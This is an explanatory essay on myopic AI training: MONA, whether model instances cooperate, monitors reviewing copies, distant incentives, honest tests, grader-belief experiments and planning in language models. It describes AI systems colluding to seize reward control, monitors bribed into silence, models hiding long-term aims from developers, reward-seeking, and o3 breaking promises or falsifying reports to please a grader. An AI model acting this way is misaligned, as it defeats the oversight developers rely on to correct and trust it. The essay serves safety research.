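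- **Unlabelled agents.** The protection disappears if the diagram describes a person as a collection of parts, none of which counts as an agent.

The fixed forecast also creates a problem with planning. An agent that expects to do nothing after this step won't begin anything that takes two steps, including thinking a problem through. But if it expects to go on much as it is now, it can start building a factory and count on its later self to finish. Partial versions don't seem to solve this, because when Shimi and Hubinger let the agent consider just one further decision, it went back to failing on purpose in the guessing game.

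### One action or the whole episode

Developers train a language model rather than choosing its decision theory, and training tends to preserve whatever habits of reasoning bring reward. Mallen's essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as something that favours actions expected to lead to a particular result. Training selects a motivation to the extent that the behaviour resulting from that motivation causes it to be selected.

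By this reasoning, ordinary policy-gradient training should push reward-seekers toward causal decision theory. An instance that gives up reward because a copy might do the same receives less reward, so training makes that action less likely. A later comment under *Open Problems with Myopia* makes this argument with two reservations. The training has to include situations in which instances can help each other at a cost, and selection between whole models, as in population-based training, could favour cooperation again. The commenter was less confident about a system that suspects it is in a simulation. The imagined simulator's incentives would mostly match the real ones during training, so training would do little to correct the suspicion.

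The amount of cooperation a developer has to worry about also depends on which actions share a goal. In a January 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen calls the actions that share a given action's goal its "terminal allies". If a system wants reward on the episode, all its actions in that episode are allies. If it wants only the return on its current action, no other action is an ally, so a run of 500 actions is more like 500 selfish agents acting in turn.

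Training with a single reward at the end can't favour either wanting the total for the whole run or wanting the return on the current action, but MONA can, because it gives different actions different returns. When the coding agent writes its own tests, a system that wants the total writes easy tests, while one that wants the return on the current action writes thorough tests, which MONA reinforces. MONA therefore favours the second motivation over the first, though it might instead produce a mixture of other habits.

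Developers may also encourage this motivation by accident. Some algorithms cap how much training can change the probability of a single action, which leaves the incentives for different actions slightly inconsistent. Mallen thinks the motivation is less plausible when each action is a single token, because working out the best choice for every token would take too much computation. A system could rely on habits instead, though.

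He suggests that a developer could train such a system and then set the approval to zero in deployment. Each action's return would again equal the final reward, so the actions would work together on the task and the system would be as useful as an ordinary reward-seeker. This removes MONA's main protection, since a multi-step hack that raises the final reward would now increase the return of every action in it. The approach might still protect against a takeover, which would be nearly impossible to complete in one action.

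Even that protection depends on the instances failing to cooperate. Suppose forty instances, each taking one action, could together seize control of the reward system. Once the last instance has control, it gains nothing by rewarding the first thirty-nine. If they foresee this, they have no reason to help. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after a story about a stranded traveller who can get a lift only if he is someone who will pay the driver later. Each instance would also prefer to let the others take the risk of being caught.

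Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring. A system that already controlled its rewards would give up almost nothing by rewarding the others in return, so it would be enough for it to care about them slightly, or to have a rough tendency to accept deals that benefit everyone and require little from it. His view seems right for actions within one run, where the system chooses each action with access to the same context and its earlier reasoning. Separate instances would find such a deal harder to arrange if they could pass each other only small amounts of information and that information was inspected.

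### An instance that monitors another

Many developers use one instance of a model to monitor another, which would be useless if the two cooperated. Mallen expects a system that wants reward only on its own episode to report a copy of itself. It would get no reward from the copy's success, and the case it is reviewing might be a training example that rewards honest reporting.

Rewarding a monitor for reporting a copy's misbehaviour stops working when the misbehaviour is too subtle for people to recognise, because the monitor then has no reason to expect a reward. A system that mainly wants to remain in use is a worse monitor from the start, because it may expect that exposing a copy will lead the developer to withdraw both. Some training methods reward an attempt for beating other attempts at the same task, which could produce systems that want to do better than their copies. Such systems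 would be less likely to collude, but they might sabotage each other.

### Caring about reward in other episodes

A system could also want reward for all instances with its weights. The instances would then share an aim, so they wouldn't need a clever decision theory to act together. Anders Woodruff and Mallen examined this possibility in their 2026 essay, where they put the odds at 55% for the narrower aim of reward on the current episode alone and 45% for the broader one.

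Training before reinforcement learning might lead instances to adopt the broader aim of seeking reward for every instance of the model. Texts refer to an AI by its model name, and developers deliberately train a consistent character into every instance. If a model learns this before it begins to seek reward, its weights may be the most obvious "self" to seek reward for. Woodruff and Mallen cite a suggestive example in which researchers trained a model to cheat, then asked it to write instructions for a program that detects cheating. The model reasoned about how to weaken the instructions, although the program would not be used on that episode and the benefit would have gone to other instances. But the researchers had trained the model to cheat, so the example shows little about ordinary training.

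If episodes affect one another, training can work against the broader aim of gaining reward beyond the current episode. Suppose a model cheats on a task and is then offered a separate reward for honestly confessing. A model that wants only that reward will confess, but one that wants reward in future episodes might keep quiet so that developers don't fix the loophole. Keeping quiet earns less of the confession reward, so training weakens whatever caused it. The same happens when an instance neglects its own part of a shared program to help with another's, or spends effort leaving clues for later episodes.

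The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of how behaviours spread in reinforcement learning, has a formula that makes the condition clear. In a common kind of training, a model makes several attempts at each task, and the algorithm compares their rewards. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, and those attempts do better than the rest by an average of Ā (on a scale that adjusts for the spread of rewards), each batch of training changes the behaviour's weight by

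Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Suppose a model helps other episodes in 20% of its attempts, at an average cost of 0.5 on this scale. The change is −0.1κη per batch, so the behaviour fades. If episodes never affect each other, the aim behind it costs nothing, Ā is zero, and training leaves it alone however long it runs. Ā is also zero if the model keeps the aim but never acts on it in training.

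Isolating episodes keeps later results from reaching earlier stages, but it also removes the situations that would teach an instance not to favour others. A developer could get both benefits by isolating most of the training and adding some tasks where instances interact, each has its own reward, and helping another instance lowers that reward. MONA's steps already interact in this way, because each step has its own reward and leaves its work for the next.

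The remaining question is whether a model with the broader aim would learn to hide it or lose it. Woodruff and Mallen give several reasons to expect it to lose the aim:

- The two aims differ only in whose reward counts, so a small change to the weights may be enough to turn one into the other.
- Opportunities to help other instances come up constantly in training, whereas an AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips knows it can't do so yet. The temptation makes mistakes more likely, and training acts on mistakes.
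- Some systems might want reward for all instances, but only this afternoon. They would have no reason to protect their aims against a change that takes effect later.

But a model that seeks reward already studies how its developers oversee it, which gives it most of what it needs to hide an aim. A model that aims to reach deployment will also try to pass the developers' inspection, while one that cares only about the current episode has no reason to care about the result. Developers who reject models that look bad may therefore keep the ones that hide their aims. After deployment, notes passed between instances could extend a model's aim to other episodes. An instance might not resist this, because caring slightly more about other episodes hardly changes what it does in the current one.

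They lean toward the narrow aim mainly because they don't expect near-future models to be good at protecting their aims, and because a model's idea of itself seems easy to change. They also note that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests it partly identified with the single instance. That is thin evidence for a difference of ten percentage points, and they themselves call the odds tentative.

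### Rewards from a distance

An instance that seeks only its own reward may still respond to someone other than its developer who offers to supply it. Mallen asked about this in the title of a February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* The January essay for Redwood Research describes some ways this could happen. A misbehaving instance could tell its monitor that, once it has taken control, it will reward the monitor for having stayed silent. Giving that reward would take very little of such a powerful system's resources, so the monitor might expect it even without an explicit offer. Or a system might suspect that it is already in a simulation, run by a future AI that rewards those who helped it. Carlsmith had raised a similar possibility.

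An offer like this is more tempting when the instance has less to lose by accepting it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a monitor expects 0.95 for reporting an obvious attack. A promise of 1 for staying silent, with nothing if the promise is broken, is worth accepting only if the monitor thinks it is at least 95% likely to be kept. But if the attack is so subtle that developers would give the same reward either way, even a 1% chance of an extra reward makes silence the better choice. Distant offers should therefore matter most where oversight is already weak. Capping rewards helps only if the system doesn't value some larger reward from outside the scale.

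A developer can make such promises harder to keep. Mallen suggests that monitoring software could delete its record of each monitor's run, so that nobody could later train on that run. Developers would lose little, because they could run the monitor again on the same input if they wanted to correct a mistake. Deletion wouldn't rule out a promise to recreate the monitor in a simulation. Developers can also make offers of their own. Redwood Research points out that many systems of this kind would be satisfied by a modest or trivial offer, and that their instances generally don't share a goal that would keep them acting together if they were offered something better.

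Some systems might ignore distant offers altogether. Mallen describes a reward-seeker that always acts as if it is in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't, and imagines the most likely way it could still be in training. If it imagines an ordinary training episode with an ordinary grader, promises from a future AI would have little influence on it. Training gives this habit some advantage, since a system that wrongly believes it has been deployed may slack off and lose reward. The advantage may be slight, though, if a system is never as confident of being deployed during training as it is later on.

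### Varied training

All of this assumes that training produces systems that seek reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner questioned that assumption for commonly used policy-gradient methods. A system can collect a lot of reward even if it would not choose reward over finishing the task. For example, a coding model may have learned to write code that works rather than to seek reward.

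More recent theory suggests that the answer depends on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reasoning about reward with habits that earn reward without that reasoning. In the model, the rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to win out, but enough variety always makes up for a low starting point. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) presents a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

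Suppose a developer can run 100,000 training attempts, divided evenly among environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced in at most 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that falls to 100. A strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced in all 100,000 attempts in both cases, as long as what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

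The evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training sided more with their grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect in the open model Olmo 3.

This prediction is a problem for someone building a system out of short stages, because a general-purpose model that can fill any stage needs varied training, which should favour reward-seeking. A model that only extracts figures from invoices could learn from a narrow set of tasks, but the developer would then need a separate model for each kind of stage. Varied training also doesn't determine whose reward the system will seek. If the training environments never bring two instances together, they would not change how much an instance cares about the others, however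 many environments there are.

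## Testing whether the result is myopic

A developer who runs the training can check the training horizon by reading the code. Someone judging a finished system often can't, because another company trained it, or because its instances have since spent months reading each other's notes. That person has to rely on how the system behaves and what researchers can find inside it. The main options are:

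| Test | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Change one early fact and rerun the later stages | Whether something carries over from an early stage to a later decision | The later stage may have a good reason to react |
| Offer a gain now that costs more later | Whether the system gives up present reward for later reward | The system may imitate far-sighted people or recognise the test |
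| Honestly offer the system control of its own reward | Whether it will risk its future for reward now | The system may not believe the offer |
| Change its beliefs about what its grader wants | Whether it acts to please the grader | Short-sighted and far-sighted systems may both do so |
| Look for plans in its internal activity | Whether it prepares for words it hasn't written yet | A plan may end with the answer |

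### Swapped facts and tempting offers

In MONA's loan experiment, the researchers exposed a message that the monitor had missed by swapping each applicant's nationality. The same test works on any system built from stages. The tester changes one fact that only an early stage receives, then checks whether later decisions change.

Suppose one stage writes a program and a later stage accepts or rejects it. The tester tells the first stage either that an outside auditor will inspect the program or that nobody will, and gives the later stage neither message. Because a model's output varies between runs, the tester needs many runs of each version. With 100 runs each, acceptance rates of 62% and 60% could easily differ by chance, but a gap as large as 90% to 60% would be very unlikely to.

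A difference shows that something got through to the reviewer, but it doesn't show why. The first stage may have written a better program for the auditor, and the reviewer may have been right to accept it. The tester can rule this out by keeping the program the same and changing only the note that comes with it. If the tester finds no difference, that result applies only to the facts the tester thought to change.

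A tester can also offer the system a gain now that leads to a larger loss later, as in the prisoner's dilemma test for simple learners. Varying the amounts gives a rough measure of how much the system values the future. If it won't give up 1 point now for 2 points at the next step but will for 5, it values a later point at between 0.2 and 0.5 of a present one. The later points can go to the next step of the same run, to another instance working that day, or to the next version of the model, which shows roughly whose gains the system will give up points for.

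The points offered to a language model are usually just numbers in a prompt, so the model may treat the offer as a puzzle rather than a chance to gain something.

### An early experiment with language models

In late 2022, Murphy and Megan described on the forum LessWrong what they believed was the first public test of myopia in machine learning models. They showed language models two answers, labelled A and B, and told them to pick one at random. One answer was abusive and full of false claims, while the other was a friendly offer of help. They measured only how likely each model was to begin with "A" or "B". Since the letters themselves are harmless, they reasoned that a model that avoided the abusive answer's letter must be influenced by the words that would follow it.

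The test used 1,088 prompts with one friendly and one abusive answer, plus 1,122 control prompts in which both answers were friendly or both were abusive. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, trained only to predict the next token, showed almost no preference. OpenAI had further trained most of the four InstructGPT models on responses that people had written or rated highly. Three of the four clearly favoured the friendly answer's letter.

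The researchers then realised that this didn't demonstrate foresight. The abusive text was already in the prompt, next to its letter, so a model could avoid the letter because of that text without considering what it would write next. They planned a follow-up comparing prompts that asked only for a letter with prompts that asked the model to repeat the chosen answer in full. If a model avoided the abusive option more strongly when it would have to repeat the text, that would be better evidence of looking ahead.

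Readers disagreed about what would count as evidence. One described three ways to make a model avoid offensive answers: tell it that the assistant in the conversation is never offensive, train it to imitate a model that has been told this, or reward inoffensive conversations. People who replied called the result myopic in the first case but probably not in the last. The commenter saw no reason for the distinction, since the model would behave the same way. If so, a purely behavioural test could not tell the cases apart.

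Another commenter argued that even plain GPT-3 looks ahead, because it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces the noun. After a description of an orange predator from India, GPT-3 rated "a" more likely, apparently because it predicted that "tiger" would follow. Murphy and Megan replied that predicting "tiger" to get "a" right is still myopic. By their definition, a model is non-myopic only if it will predict the next token less well in order to predict later ones better.

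### Honest tests

Alex Mallen's essay for Redwood Research describes a test with a much larger temptation, which he calls an honest test. Developers put a system in an isolated container and truthfully offer it full control of its own weights and training. A system that seeks only reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it predicts that the developers may then not deploy it. A system that seeks to stay in use should decline the offer and keep that aim hidden.

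Accepting therefore suggests that the system has bad aims, but it is also fairly good evidence that its scope is short. Declining is harder to interpret, because the system may be well behaved, far-sighted or suspicious of the offer.

Suppose accepting the offer earns the maximum reward of 1 if it is genuine and 0 if it is a trick, while ordinary good behaviour earns 0.6. A system that cares only about present reward will accept if it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine. A system that also values staying in use, at 0.5, will never accept, because good behaviour is worth 1.1 to it and accepting is worth at most 1. The test therefore distinguishes the two only if the system thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine.

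Mallen thinks systems may well not believe such offers, because an honest offer looks the same to them as a trap in which developers wait for misbehaviour and then train against it. Developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the system to trust them, but he warns that this might not work. Training a system to decline would spoil the test, since the system might just learn not to believe the offers. Developers who keep rejecting models that accept may also select one that wants to stay in use.

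Accepting the offer doesn't rule out a slight long-term ambition. A system with one would probably still accept, because the immediate reward would outweigh that ambition. But Mallen thinks the same system might work against its developers at other times, when it would lose almost no reward by doing so.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Capable models often recognise a test from the prompt. To avoid this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed a model's beliefs before testing it (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if certain facts were true.

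They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the automatic grader used in training rewards one trivial coding style, such as single quotation marks, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite, such as double quotation marks. The second copy learned the reverse. In a control version, an invented EU law took the place of users or leadership.

The test requires the grader and users to have conflicting preferences. If a model learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks, it might assume that users like them too and use them to please users. When the preferences conflict, the researchers can measure whose preference the model follows. If it used double quotation marks in 80% of programs when the grader preferred them and in 30% when the grader preferred single ones, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

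The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, no matter which party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. Højmark and colleagues recorded how often it broke the promise:

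| Version of o3 | Believes the grader wants the task finished and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model could falsify reports to regulators showed the same pattern.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one coding style rose from 33 points to 86 after this training. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The researchers also trained models to please one particular party, and the method usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

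The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to recall the documents during the test.

This method's main limitation as a test of myopia is that it doesn't measure the scope of a model's goals. A model will side with the grader if it wants approval for one program, if it wants every instance to score well, or if it seeks approval so that developers won't change its aims. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a reward-seeker cares only about the current episode, for which the tentative odds are 55–45.

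A variation on the method could test scope more directly. A developer could teach one copy of the model that grades affect only the current task, and teach another that grades decide which model stays in use next year. If the second copy broke more promises than the first to please the grader, it would probably care about more than the current task.

### Does predicting the next word make a model myopic?

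Language models begin by learning to predict the next token, which sounds as short-sighted as training can be. In one sense it is, because the training text is fixed and a model can't improve its score by steering toward text that is easier to predict. It also has no reason to sacrifice one prediction for another if it can make both perfectly. The probability of two tokens in a row is

P(first) × P(second, given the first)

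so a model that always gives the right probabilities for the next token also gives the right probabilities for longer passages.

However, as Carlsmith noted, training also gives the computation at one token credit for helping with later predictions.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways a model's computation at one token can help at a later one. In pre-caching, the model computes something at token 5 because it will help at token 9, even though it doesn't help at token 5. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps at token 5, and the result happens to help at token 9 as well. For example, working out who "she" refers to in a story helps with the next verb and may still help a paragraph later.

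To separate the two, they changed how training gives credit. Let ℓⱼ be the prediction error at position j, and θᵢ the weights as the model uses them at position i. Ordinary training adds up

∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ for every pair of positions with j ≥ i

so the computation at position i gets credit for later predictions. Their myopic training keeps only the terms with j = i. The model can still use what it computed earlier, but it gets no credit for preparing anything. The difference in error between the two methods shows how much pre-caching helps.

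The first test used an artificial problem in which the model sometimes had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add the results. This is much easier if the model computes the function for each number as it arrives. When 30% of the answers required this sum, the error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, which is not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

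The results for English text were very different. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The average error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could use only the current token had an error of 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. At this size, breadcrumbs seem to account for most of what models do.

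Pre-caching became more important in larger models, with sizes tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. These experiments used passages of only 64 tokens and models far smaller than today's, so GPT-2's small gap is a poor guide to current models.

### Models that choose a rhyme in advance

Rhyming poetry is a good way to look for planning, because a poet who knows the last word of a line can lead up to it. In 2025, Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" (summarised in Jacopin, 2026, *Planning or Improvisation?*). Internal features (patterns of activity associated with particular concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the next line. When Anthropic's researchers injected a feature for a different word in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features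 for planned words in only about half of the poems, so the model may sometimes have improvised.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) proposed a stricter definition of planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word and also shape the words before it. They tested this using "a" and "an", the example from the forum discussion. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model needs "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Among Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, the two smallest always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when it was needed, but did so less often when the researchers switched off features such as the one for "accountant".

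The same models planned less when they wrote couplets, where they represented a rhyme in advance but seldom chose earlier words to lead up to it. Steering the larger models toward a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

Researchers can also find information inside a model that the model doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break. The classifiers worked well on the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tried. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the lines switched to the other poem's rhyme, although this estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost no lines switched,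 and the models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

Jacopin tried a similar replacement in models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Only 11 of 1,260 lines used the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin interprets this as a limit on which models plan this way rather than a refutation of Anthropic's result.

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also prepared for later ones.

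Most of these models are much weaker than the best ones today. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage more planning, because a model that learns from its own output has to deal with the results of its earlier choices. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

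### Planning an answer and caring about what follows

A model that chooses the rhyme "rabbit" before writing a line of a poem is planning ahead, but perhaps only to the end of the line. Its plan may not take into account what the reader does with the poem or whether the developer keeps using the model. Training that rewards the whole reply also rewards planning within it. The safety argument for myopia is about planning for later benefits, such as influence after training ends.

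This makes internal evidence harder to use. If ordinary models choose rhymes in advance, finding a plan is not much of a warning sign, and the tester has to find out how far ahead the model plans. In the discussion of the 2022 experiment, one of its designers quoted Hubinger's argument that this should be much harder than checking whether a model plans over several steps at all. None of the rhyme studies looked for goals that extended beyond the poem.

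A test can also mistake a myopic model for one that pursues long-term goals. A model can write a detailed ten-year plan for a company because its training text contains similar plans, even if it has no goals concerning the company's future.

### Why passing every test isn't proof

Xu and Hubinger pointed out that any fixed sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. For a record of everything a system did, one such goal gives 1 point for each action that matches the record and 0 for any other action. A system pursuing only the next point would have behaved the same way, even if the record shows a fraud that took months to prepare. A tester therefore has to make some assumptions about which goals are plausible to infer myopia from behaviour.

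A far-sighted system that wants to avoid retraining can also take the immediate gain in every test it recognises. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that reward-seekers can look identical to well-intentioned systems while a grader is watching. Their paper includes a transcript, chosen as an illustration, in which GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sides with the user.

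Passing a test for myopia is weaker evidence the more often a far-sighted system would pass too. Suppose a tester is initially 50% confident that a system is myopic, and that myopic systems always pass. If far-sighted systems pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the tester's confidence to 83%. If they pass 95% of the time because they recognise the test, a pass raises it to only 51%. Repeating similar tests adds little, since a system that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

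Internal tests are harder to fool in this way, but they can miss what researchers don't know how to look for. Jacopin's search relied on features that directly promote a rhyming word, so it could have missed a plan that the model represented differently. A model's concern about next year would be even harder to find, because there may be no single word to search for.
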